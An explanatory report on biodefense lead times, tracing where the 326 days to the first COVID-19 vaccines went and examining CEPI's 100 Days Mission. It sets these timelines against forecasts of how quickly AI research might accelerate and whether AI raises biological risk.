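# Biodefense lead times: the 100 Days Mission and whether pandemic defences can be built during a fast AI takeoff

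## What is a biodefense lead time, and why would the speed of AI matter to it?

Biodefense is the work of protecting people against outbreaks of infectious disease, whether the pathogen spills over from animals, escapes from a laboratory or is released on purpose. Its tools include vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests, masks, cleaner indoor air and networks that detect outbreaks early. Each takes time to put in place, and its lead time is how far ahead of need the work has to start.

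Some forecasters expect AI to go from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it within a few years or even months, a transition they call a takeoff. AI may also make it easier for more people to do dangerous biology. If both happen, the danger could grow faster than governments and companies usually build defences.

### Three kinds of time

People use "lead time" for three different delays, all of which occur in fire protection. A town may need two years to build a fire station and train a crew. A cable may smoulder behind a wall for twenty minutes before the smoke alarm sounds. After someone calls, the fire engine may need eight minutes to arrive and get water on the fire.

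In biodefense, the two years correspond to build time, the time needed to create a defensive capability such as a factory, a stockpile or a sensor network. The twenty minutes correspond to the detection delay, the time from the first human infection until someone recognizes that a new outbreak is under way. The eight minutes correspond to response time, the time from that recognition until people are protected, using whatever capabilities already exist.

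Build time can start years before an outbreak, but detection delay and response time run only while people are infecting one another, so each day of them does more harm than the day before. This is the usual argument for building early. A sensor network that takes years to install can later cut weeks from the detection delay, and a factory standing ready can cut months from the response time. If the defences haven't been built when an outbreak starts, the response time includes the time needed to build them.

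### How an outbreak grows

Early in an epidemic each infected person infects, on average, more than one other, and the total grows by multiplication. The doubling time is the number of days in which the number of infections doubles. (AI researchers use the same phrase for trends in computing power and in the length of task a model can complete; here it refers to infections.) If *N₀* people have had the infection on the day of detection and the doubling time is *d* days, the total after *t* days of unchecked growth is

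*N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)*.

Starting from 1,000 infections at detection, the formula gives these totals:

| Doubling time | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 181,000 | 32.8 million | 33.6 billion |
| 7 days | 19,500 | 380,000 | 20 million |
| 30 days | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,100 |

These rates are realistic. COVID-19 cases doubled roughly every three or four days in several European and American cities in March 2020, before restrictions took hold, and cases in the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic doubled roughly every two to four weeks, depending on the country.

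One entry in the table is impossible because it exceeds the world's population of about 8 billion, which the four-day row passes around day 92. Growth would slow well before then, because a pathogen runs out of people to infect. If each case infects three others at the start, the epidemic stops growing once two-thirds of the population is immune, since two of every three would-be infections then fail. Behaviour usually changes sooner, as people stay at home when they see others dying, and health authorities isolate cases and trace contacts. Outbreaks also move through households, workplaces and cities, so one town can be saturated while the next has no cases. The formula is best read as a description of the first weeks, and of what happens if nobody does anything.

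Going from one infection to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so an outbreak detected at 1,000 infections has been spreading for some 40 days at the fastest rate in the table and about 300 days at the slowest. Recognising it ten days earlier, and responding just as quickly, would mean over four-fifths fewer people infected when help arrived if the doubling time were four days, but only about a fifth fewer if it were 30 days.

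How much a vaccine helps on day 100 therefore depends on how fast the disease spreads. In the table's slow outbreak, about ten thousand people have had the disease by then, and contact tracing may have already contained it. In the fastest outbreak, the vaccine comes too late for most people unless something else has slowed transmission, and those other defences have to be stockpiled or built into ventilation systems beforehand.

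### Vaccines, trials and alarms

Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests used against an outbreak. A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless version or fragment of the pathogen, so that the body recognises the real one later. Developers once had to work out a new production method for nearly every disease. A vaccine platform is a reusable method in which only the part specific to the pathogen changes. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's own cells use to make the fragment, while a viral vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver the instructions. The manufacturing process and much of the safety experience carry over from one vaccine to the next on the same platform.

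Developers using a vaccine platform still need to know which fragment of the virus to show the immune system. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its publication *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* describes how years of work on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had taught researchers to target the spike protein on the coronavirus's surface. Prototype vaccines are meant to provide a similar head start. Researchers develop and test a vaccine against one member of a virus family, then adapt it when a relative emerges. About 260 viruses are known to infect humans, but they belong to roughly 25 families. The first COVID-19 vaccine reached emergency use 326 days after scientists identified the virus, compared with almost 1,800 days for the previous record, set by a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. CEPI wants to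 cut the time to 100 days.

Most of the time between designing a vaccine and using it is spent testing whether it is safe and works. In a Phase 1 trial, investigators give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to look for common side effects, choose a dose and see whether the immune system responds. Phase 2 includes hundreds of people of more varied age and health, and investigators use the results to settle the dose and schedule. Phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. Thousands or tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a comparison injection, and investigators wait to see who falls ill.

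The wait for enough people to fall ill in a vaccine trial is hard to shorten because it depends on the epidemic. Suppose a trial has 30,000 people, half of them unvaccinated. If 1% of the unvaccinated half fall ill over three months, that is 150 cases, and a vaccine that prevents 80% of illness would leave about 30 in the other half, which is a clear difference. If the outbreak is fading and only 0.1% fall ill, the comparison is 15 cases against 3, and the result is much less certain. A correlate of protection, meaning a measurable immune response that predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected, can sometimes replace the wait with a blood test, but researchers have to establish the correlate first, and they won't have done so for a truly new pathogen.

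Emergency authorisation allows people to receive a product before it has a full licence. The regulator must judge that, in the emergency, the product's known and likely benefits outweigh its known and likely risks, and it can withdraw the authorisation if later data look bad. Regulators may still require trials. For COVID-19 vaccines, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for Phase 3 results showing at least 50% efficacy, and for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose.

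The formal international alarm is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares one, on the advice of a committee of experts, when an extraordinary event threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The declaration carries recommendations to governments but does not by itself produce doses or money. It normally comes some time after doctors recognise the outbreak. WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, a month after the first reports from Wuhan. A promise of a vaccine within a given number of days therefore has to specify which of these events the count starts from.

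### How long a takeoff might last

Forecasters separate the date at which AI reaches some level of ability from the speed of progress after that. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, uses "timelines" only for the time until an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher exists. Takeoff is the period after that, up to superintelligence and beyond. The distinction matters for biodefense because a late but sudden takeoff leaves years to build defences but little time to correct mistakes once it starts, while an early and gradual one leaves less time to prepare but more time to correct mistakes.

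Opinions on how long takeoff would last range from months to many years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject, argued that it would be fast. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that it would be slow, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year, so that people would see the acceleration coming. More recent forecasts give probabilities. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, some simulations go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress depends on more computing power.

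Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, puts the chance that superintelligence follows within a year of fully automated coding at 30%, and within three years at 60%, leaving 40% for a longer takeoff or none at all. With his own settings, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could speed up takeoff. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are educated guesses.

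In this model, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI ability to take less time than the one before. AI systems get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the forecasters call research taste, but good ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, the doublings speed up even without additional chips. Otherwise, progress slows to the pace that new hardware allows.

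*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, uses "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (September 2026), uses the phrase only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It studies a milder condition, called self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

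The condition comes down to multiplying three quantities. One is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. Another is how strongly a model's capabilities respond to better algorithms, for which they take a value of about 6.5. The remaining one, and the hardest to measure, is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

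*return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1*.

With the values above, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain an acceleration. The speed-ups reported for AI engineers suggest that the real gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the whole product about 0.6, so on this estimate the loop is too weak.

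The estimate is very rough, and Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the return has been rising recently, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. For now, a product below 1 is evidence against a self-sustaining takeoff, but AI can still improve quickly for as long as companies keep adding chips and researchers, which they have been doing at about threefold a year.

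The same paper raises the possibility that an acceleration would stay confined to coding, mathematics and other work where a computer can easily check the answer, while broader abilities lag behind. AI research would then speed up much more than the rest of the economy. This matters for medicine because vaccine trials and factory construction are among the kinds of work that are hardest to check automatically.

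There are few direct measurements of how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2026. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), and means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it does not work fully on its own in any measured area.

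A rise of that size in six months is striking, but Anthropic measured it itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company has acknowledged that the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. The share of tasks that a model leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If the remaining steps are the slow ones, handing over a quarter of the work may save much less than a quarter of the time.

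The length of a takeoff also depends partly on people's choices. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace in September 2026, while President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules. A slowdown would leave more time to build defences.

### Whether AI raises the biological danger

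Causing a serious outbreak has always required knowledge, skill, equipment and patience, and the general worry is that AI could reduce how much of each a person needs. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats lower barriers to knowledge as the most immediate risk, since a model can explain scientific literature and help with problems that once took years of experience to solve. It considers AI-assisted design a more distant but more consequential danger. The need for laboratories, trained people and experimental testing is still a physical obstacle, although the paper judges that this obstacle is weakening. It also considers outbreak detection too reactive, because health systems often notice a threat only after it has begun to spread.

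Good experiments on the first of these worries are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), released in February, reports the largest published one, a randomized trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little lab experience worked alone on a series of biology lab tasks. Half had only the internet. The others also had the leading language models of the time, without the safety filters that normally block certain answers. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759).

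Those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval still included no benefit. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months. It is weak evidence about people who already have training, and the models have improved since.

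AI companies have acted without waiting for conclusive trials. They set capability thresholds in their own safety policies and judge for themselves whether a model has reached one. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger biological safeguards on new models as a precaution, saying they had not established that the models were dangerous enough to require them. The Belfer Center finds such policies useful but notes that they are voluntary, vary between companies and are vulnerable to competitive pressure.

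None of this establishes when the danger will come, or that it will come suddenly. Lifland's 30% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year is one forecaster's judgement, and a faster takeoff in AI research might not raise biological risk equally fast. But a chance of that size is high enough to plan for. The planning differs between defences because a design on a computer, a trial, a factory and a million ventilation systems take very different amounts of time to complete. People disagree about whether this work could wait until a takeoff had begun. Which defences could be ready in time if the danger can rise within months?

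## Where did the 326 days go in developing the first COVID-19 vaccines?

The 326 days run from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, to 2 December, when the United Kingdom authorised the vaccine that Pfizer had developed with the German company BioNTech. It was still the evening of 10 January in the United States when the sequence appeared, so American accounts often count one more day. China and Russia had already begun vaccinating some people, before any large trial had shown that their vaccines worked. The 326 days don't cover the whole response. Doctors in Wuhan had recognised the outbreak by the end of December 2019, and most of the world waited until well into 2021 for a dose.

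Moderna, an American company working with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), finished 16 days later. The two programmes are easy to compare because their vaccines both use mRNA to show the immune system the same protein and entered Phase 3 trials on the same day.

| Stage | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence published to programme start (BioNTech) or finished design (Moderna) | 16 days (27 January) | 2 days (13 January) |
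| To first person injected | 87 days (23 April) | 63 days (16 March) |
| To start of Phase 3 | 95 days (27 July) | 133 days (27 July) |
| To final efficacy result | 114 days (18 November) | 126 days (30 November) |
| To first authorisation | 14 days (2 December, UK) | 18 days (18 December, US) |
| Total | 326 days | 342 days |

The Pfizer-BioNTech dates come from *Project Lightspeed*, BioNTech's own calendar. Human trials, counted from the first injection to the final efficacy result, took 209 of the 326 days for Pfizer-BioNTech and 259 of the 342 days for Moderna.

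### From the sequence to the first injection

Moderna's design was quick because the NIH researchers already knew what they wanted to build. They made two small changes to the spike sequence within 24 hours of its release, and production to the standard required for human use began within five days (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*).

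Moderna spent most of the next two months making and testing a small batch. According to Moderna (2020), the company completed the batch on 7 February, 25 days after finalizing the sequence, then tested its quality for 17 days before shipping it to the NIH. The first volunteer received a dose 21 days later. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) attributes those 21 days to regulatory review and the start of the trial.

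Developers usually finish much of their animal testing before they make doses for people, but here they did both at the same time. By the first injection, Corbett and colleagues had shown that cells produced the intended protein and that several strains of mice made antibodies against it. They also exposed vaccinated mice to the virus, in one experiment 13 weeks after the second dose. The result of that experiment could only have come after people had joined the trial.

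BioNTech dosed its first volunteer 38 days after Moderna did. It had chosen to test four vaccine candidates at once, with different mRNA formats and target proteins (BioNTech, 2020).

### Choosing a dose

Moderna's lead had disappeared by July, mainly because of how the two companies organised their early trials. Moderna's Phase 1 compared doses of 25, 100 and 250 micrograms in groups of about 15 people. Each person needed two injections 28 days apart and then time to produce antibodies, so each group would have taken about six weeks even in a perfectly run trial. The first results came on 18 May, 63 days after the trial began.

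Moderna then dropped the highest dose and started a separate Phase 2 trial of 600 people on 29 May. It still expected the Phase 3 dose to be between 25 and 100 micrograms, and eventually chose 100. Phase 3 began 59 days after Phase 2, although investigators planned to follow the Phase 2 volunteers for a year after their second injection.

Pfizer and BioNTech ran all the trial phases under one continuous protocol, so they did not have to close one trial and open another. They chose their final candidate in July. The *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* attributes the choice to the candidate's ability to produce neutralising antibodies, which block infection, with fewer reactions such as fever.

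### Waiting for people to fall ill

How long an efficacy trial has to wait for cases depends on its size, the infection rate and the vaccine itself. Suppose a trial has *N* people, half of them vaccinated, and a fraction *a* of the unvaccinated half falls ill each month. If the vaccine has efficacy *e*, the unvaccinated half produces *aN/2* cases a month and the vaccinated half produces *(1 − e)* times as many. The time to reach a target of *C* cases is therefore

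*t = C / [(N/2) × a × (2 − e)]*.

Pfizer and BioNTech's main analysis covered about 36,000 people with no sign of earlier infection. About 0.6% of the unvaccinated group fell ill each month, and the vaccine prevented 95% of cases. With those values the formula gives 113 cases a month, so the 170 cases in the final analysis should have taken 1.5 months. That is also the average time for which investigators counted each participant's infections. Other trials with the same target would have taken longer or shorter:

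| People in the analysis | Unvaccinated people falling ill per month | Vaccine efficacy | Time to 170 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 0.6% | 95% | 1.5 months |
| 36,000 | 0.6% | 50% | 1.0 month |
| 36,000 | 0.06% | 95% | 15 months |
| 3,600 | 0.6% | 95% | 15 months |

A trial of a weaker vaccine reaches its target number of cases sooner because more of the vaccinated people fall ill. A country that controls its epidemic well is a poor place to test a vaccine. *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins*, from the NIH's infectious-disease institute (NIAID), says that investigators would use public health data and modelling to favour trial sites near places with sustained high infection rates. More than three-quarters of the people in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial lived in the United States, where infections rose steeply that autumn.

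The formula covers only the time after vaccination. Pfizer and BioNTech gave the two injections 21 days apart and began counting cases a week after the second, so the first participant could not count as a case until late August. Recruiting the rest took months.

Moderna's trial shows how few cases can be enough to establish whether a vaccine works. Healio's *FDA committee recommends authorizing second COVID-19 vaccine in US* (2020) reports 196 cases by 21 November, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Since the groups were nearly equal in size, the efficacy is roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94%.

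### Why more infections would not have helped much

Besides waiting for infections, vaccine developers had to wait for safety follow-up, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held to its two-month median. The length of that follow-up does not depend on the epidemic.

Pfizer and BioNTech's main safety group reached that point around 14 November. The typical participant in it must then have had a second injection in mid-September and a first in late August, about 29 days after Phase 3 began. This makes it possible to reconstruct the critical path, the chain of steps that cannot overlap:

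- 198 days from the sequence to the start of Phase 3
- 29 days to recruit half of the safety group
- 21 days between injections
- 60 days of follow-up
- 18 days to analyse the data and finish the review

The companies announced their first efficacy result on 9 November, from 94 cases, several days before the follow-up was complete. With twice as many infections, they would have had that result earlier but could not have applied to the FDA much sooner. If the infection rate had been a tenth of what it was, waiting for enough cases would have taken more than a year and delayed the application.

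Moderna was about a week and a half behind. Its *Briefing Document Addendum* puts the median follow-up at seven weeks in the data from 11 November. The median had passed two months in the next dataset, from 25 November.

The last row of the calendar makes the reviews look faster than they were. British regulators began receiving Pfizer and BioNTech's data in a rolling submission on 9 October, 54 days before authorising the vaccine, and the trial was still running for most of that time. The United States authorised the same vaccine nine days after Britain did. RAPS, a publication for regulatory specialists, noted in its report on the Moderna review that the FDA carries out its own analysis of a company's data.

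CEPI calculates that a programme matching the fastest time achieved by any developer at each stage would have taken less than nine months, with no change to the rules. Joi (2022), in *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?*, reports that researchers who interviewed 46 people from vaccine companies, regulators and other organisations thought better processes, data sharing and continuous review could cut the 326 days to 250. Cutting much more time would mean changing what a trial has to show, or doing more of the work before the outbreak.

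### Who paid for the overlaps

Companies normally wait for each stage to succeed before paying for the next, because most vaccine candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped the stages and accepted that some of the money would be lost. Most of the added risk was financial, but volunteers also took on some because large trials began before the smaller ones had finished.

CEPI paid for Moderna's first clinical batch. In April, the US government's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority awarded the company up to $483 million, according to Flagship Pioneering's *Moderna timeline*. On 1 May, before any Phase 1 results were out, Moderna and the Swiss manufacturer Lonza agreed to aim for up to a billion doses a year. Moderna paid some of the costs itself, including parts of Phase 3 and of the manufacturing expansion.

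Pfizer and BioNTech were also expanding production in May, while they were still comparing four candidates. Pfizer paid for much of the development. In July the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, but only if the vaccine was authorised, so the companies still bore the risk of failure.

Making doses before anyone knows whether a vaccine works is called at-risk manufacturing. It did little to shorten the 326 days, because a regulator can authorise a vaccine before many doses exist, but it let vaccination start soon after authorisation. Britain gave its first doses outside a trial on 8 December, six days after authorising the vaccine.

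### The work done before 2020

The coronavirus spike protein changes shape as it fuses with a human cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand, but the protein is unstable and tends to change to the later shape when produced on its own. NIH researchers and their colleagues encountered the same problem with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common childhood infection. They later found that two amino-acid substitutions held the spikes of several coronaviruses, including SARS and MERS, in the earlier shape. Both the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines use these substitutions.

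Corbett and colleagues had been studying MERS as a prototype for its part of the coronavirus family. Their mRNA vaccine with the stabilised MERS spike produced stronger antibody responses in mice than one with the natural spike, and it protected mice from an otherwise lethal infection. When the new virus's sequence appeared, they could make the corresponding changes to its spike without first running experiments to find where to make them.

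The delivery method also had a long history. Injected mRNA breaks down quickly and can set off inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically modifying one of its building blocks largely prevented the inflammation. Lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat, solved much of the remaining problem by protecting the mRNA and carrying it into cells. By early 2020 Moderna had given experimental vaccines for infectious diseases to more than 1,500 people and had positive Phase 1 results for seven of those vaccines. It could reuse the same lipids, chemical modification of mRNA and manufacturing process for a COVID-19 vaccine.

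Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes an agreement between Moderna and the NIH that the company would begin a dry run once the Wuhan sequence was online, to find out how fast it could respond. Moderna's previous record was ten months, for a Zika vaccine.

Past timelines give rough estimates of how long authorisation would have taken without all this. The NIH took 20 months to go from the SARS sequence in 2003 to the first injection of a vaccine in people. If Moderna had taken that long instead of 65 days, and the later stages had gone as they did, authorisation would have come after about 880 days, in June 2022. Corbett and colleagues put the usual time to prepare cell lines and clinical-grade protein for a protein vaccine at more than a year, and replacing the 65 days with one year gives October 2021. At the pace of the mumps vaccine, the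 previous record, authorisation would have come in December 2024, although nobody in the 1960s overlapped stages or spent money on this scale.

These estimates may be too pessimistic, because other developers succeeded in 2020 without mRNA. Britain authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, a viral vector carrying an unmodified spike, on 30 December. At about the same time, China gave conditional approval to a Sinopharm vaccine made by the decades-old method of growing the virus and killing it. Losing mRNA alone would have delayed the first authorisation by only a few weeks, though the alternatives were less effective. Oxford also had a head start, because it had already tested a MERS vaccine with the same vector in people. A delay of a year or more is plausible only if no platform had been ready and the old methods had failed, which could well be the case for a different virus.

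### Whether the vaccine existed in January 2020

In late 2020, The Week's *Coronavirus*, repeating a New York Magazine article, reported that Moderna had finished designing its vaccine on 13 January, before China had acknowledged that the virus could pass between people. Gigafact's *Did Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days?* confirms the date but adds that the need for trials limits how fast anyone can use a new design.

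On 13 January, Moderna had a sequence on a computer. By 7 February it had enough vaccine for a small trial but didn't know what dose to give. The dose mattered because about a fifth of volunteers on the highest one had severe reactions after the second injection, according to *mRNA vaccines*, a review of the technology. BioNTech did not settle on one vaccine until July.

The designs that disappointed are also easy to forget. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused some volunteers to test falsely positive for HIV. CureVac, another German company, used mRNA for a stabilised spike but without the chemical modification, and in 2021 it reported only 48% efficacy. A lower dose and newer variants of the virus may explain part of the difference. Still, someone choosing between these vaccines in January 2020 would have had little reason to expect such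 different outcomes.

Researchers also feared that a vaccine might make a later infection worse, which happens occasionally. In the 1960s, an RSV vaccine had this effect, and two vaccinated children died. Some experimental SARS vaccines had caused a similar reaction in animals. Corbett and colleagues looked for it by giving mice doses too low to protect them fully, and found no sign of it. Direct evidence from people came only in the autumn, when all 30 severe cases in Moderna's trial occurred in the placebo group.

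Phase 1 could not have ruled out such harms. If a vaccine injures one person in a hundred, a trial that gives it to 45 people has a 36% chance of including at least one injury. With about 19,000 vaccinated people, as in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the chance is over 80% even for a harm that affects one in ten thousand. Some harms are rarer still. Doctors did not recognise until 2021, after millions of people had received mRNA vaccines, that these vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation.

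The argument for limited use is stronger for the summer of 2020. By then Moderna had shown that its vaccine produced antibodies in people and protected animals, and the disease posed a large and well-measured danger to an 80-year-old in a badly affected city. Joi counts 1.6 million recorded deaths during the 326-day wait. A government could reasonably have offered the vaccine to people at such high risk while the trial continued. But there were few doses, and early use would have had to avoid drawing volunteers away from the trial that would show everyone else whether the vaccine worked.

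### Infecting volunteers on purpose

A human challenge trial avoids the wait for natural infections by deliberately exposing volunteers to the pathogen. Investigators give each volunteer either the vaccine or a placebo, then expose all of them in an isolation unit. If exposure infects half of unprotected volunteers and the vaccine is 95% effective, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce about 25 infections in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group.

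Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed such trials for COVID-19 in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people volunteered through the campaign group 1Day Sooner. Supporters argued that the risk of death was low for healthy young adults who understood what they were agreeing to. They pointed out that society already lets people donate a kidney to a stranger, and that every month saved could spare many lives.

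Critics answered that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and knew almost nothing about the long-term effects of infection. A result in healthy 25-year-olds might not hold for the elderly, who most needed protection. 100 people are also far too few to reveal uncommon side effects, so a large safety trial would still be needed, either at the same time or afterwards.

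A challenge trial also takes time to prepare. Investigators have to produce virus to clinical standards, then find a dose that infects people reliably without making them very ill. The British government announced the first COVID-19 challenge programme in October 2020, and the first volunteers were exposed in March 2021, three months after the vaccine's authorisation. About half of the 36 unvaccinated young adults became infected, and none became seriously ill. The result reassured people about the risk to volunteers, but nobody could have known it a year earlier.

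If the same five months of preparation had started in February 2020, investigators could have had a virus dose ready in July and an efficacy result by about September, two months before the actual result. The two-month safety follow-up would still have run until mid-November. A challenge trial would therefore have made the vaccine available sooner only if regulators had also accepted a shorter follow-up, at least for the people at highest risk.

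## What is the 100 Days Mission, and how close is the world to it?

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For vaccines, that is less than a third of the 326 days they took in 2020. Human trials took up most of that time, so besides working faster, developers would have to do much of the work before the outbreak, and regulators would have to authorise vaccines on less evidence.

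CEPI announced the target in March 2021, according to McKinsey's *Accelerating pandemic response efforts*, an interview with CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett. The UK Government's *100 days mission first implementation report* says that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had already challenged the other G7 leaders that February to shorten the time from discovery to deployment, building on CEPI's target. Patrick Vallance, his chief scientific adviser, led a group of experts who drew up a plan for treatments and tests as well as vaccines. The G7 endorsed the mission in June 2021 and the G20 in October. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), a small independent body whose mandate ends in March 2027, reports on progress each year.

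### When the 100 days start and stop

In its detailed plan, CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), the clock starts when someone recognises a pandemic pathogen. When CEPI applies the target to COVID-19, however, it counts from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. People often describe the secretariat's clock as starting with a PHEIC, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) refers in some places to a threat being "identified" and in others to one being "declared". For COVID-19, the choice would have moved the deadline by up to ten weeks:

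| Event that starts the clock | Date | Day 100 | First authorisation (2 December 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports from Wuhan | 31 December 2019 | 9 April 2020 | Day 337 |
| Release of the sequence | 11 January 2020 | 20 April 2020 | Day 326 |
| PHEIC | 30 January 2020 | 9 May 2020 | Day 307 |
| WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 11 March 2020 | 19 June 2020 | Day 266 |

The gap can be much longer. WHO reported the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until August, 138 days later. A programme that waited for the declaration could have met its 100-day target and still delivered a vaccine almost eight months after WHO reported the outbreak. Any delay in detecting the outbreak adds to the total, whichever event starts the 100-day count.

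The 100 days end when a regulator first authorises the vaccine and manufacturers are ready to produce it at scale. In CEPI's plan, the first authorisation would cover only the people at highest risk, and most of the world would still be waiting for doses on day 100. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has therefore proposed a "second 100 days" for making and distributing them. In this report's terms, the mission covers only part of the response time, and meeting it depends on much build time beforehand.

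### What developers would have to prepare

CEPI developed its plan with the consultancy McKinsey, using the 46 interviews described in the previous section. It first estimated how quickly a vaccine could be developed if every developer matched the best practice of 2020 and still completed Phase 3 trials. Preparing the first doses would take five to seven weeks, early trials 13 to 15 weeks, Phase 3 about 15 weeks and review three weeks, for a total of 36 to 40 weeks, or roughly 250 to 280 days. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (Saville, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, likewise concluded that going much faster would require substantial changes in how vaccines are developed.

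The largest change is a library of prototype vaccines. Developers can test each prototype to learn which protein to target, whether it needs stabilising, what dose produces a good immune response and which animals fall ill the way people do. They can also prepare the blood tests that measure the immune response.

CEPI proposes designing up to 15 candidates for the most complex families and testing a handful of them in people for safety and dosing. Covering almost every threat could take up to 100 prototypes. In 2018, Dimitrios Gouglas and colleagues estimated that taking one epidemic vaccine from laboratory work to the end of early Phase 2 costs $31 million to $68 million if nothing fails. At that price, 100 prototypes would cost $3.1 billion to $6.8 billion, and failures would add to that.

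A vaccine approach that works against one virus may fail against another in the same family. Yellow fever and dengue are both caused by flaviviruses. One dose of the yellow fever vaccine, which dates from the 1930s, protects most people for life, while the first licensed dengue vaccine raised the risk of severe illness in people who had never had dengue. Even within one species, new variants of the COVID-19 virus escaped much of the immunity that earlier vaccines had produced. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work, and CEPI accepts that some future pandemic viruses may be similarly difficult.

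CEPI's plan has four other parts. First, it wants a network of trial sites on every continent that run ordinary studies between outbreaks, use agreed protocols and can call on volunteers who have already registered. Pfizer had something similar in 2020, an existing partnership with the trial company ICON that helped it recruit more than 44,000 people at 153 sites. Second, CEPI wants factories that stay in use between outbreaks and can switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks. The third part is better surveillance, which would give earlier warning and show who was most at risk, so that investigators could decide whom to recruit. The fourth is research into early signs in the blood that a vaccine is working, since a full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear.

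### How the 100 days would pass

CEPI allots about 30 days to making the first doses, 60 to testing them and 10 to the final review. With a good prototype, developers could design the new vaccine in two days. They would then make a clinical batch while other laboratories adapted the blood tests. As in 2020, animal studies would run alongside the first human trial, because regulators would already have safety data from other vaccines on the same platform.

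The schedule for the first month is very tight. CEPI estimates five to seven weeks for the clinical batches, with five weeks feasible for mRNA. Seven weeks would push the total to about 119 days, even if every later step went to plan. Moderna, the fastest developer in the previous section, gave its first injection 65 days after the release of the sequence.

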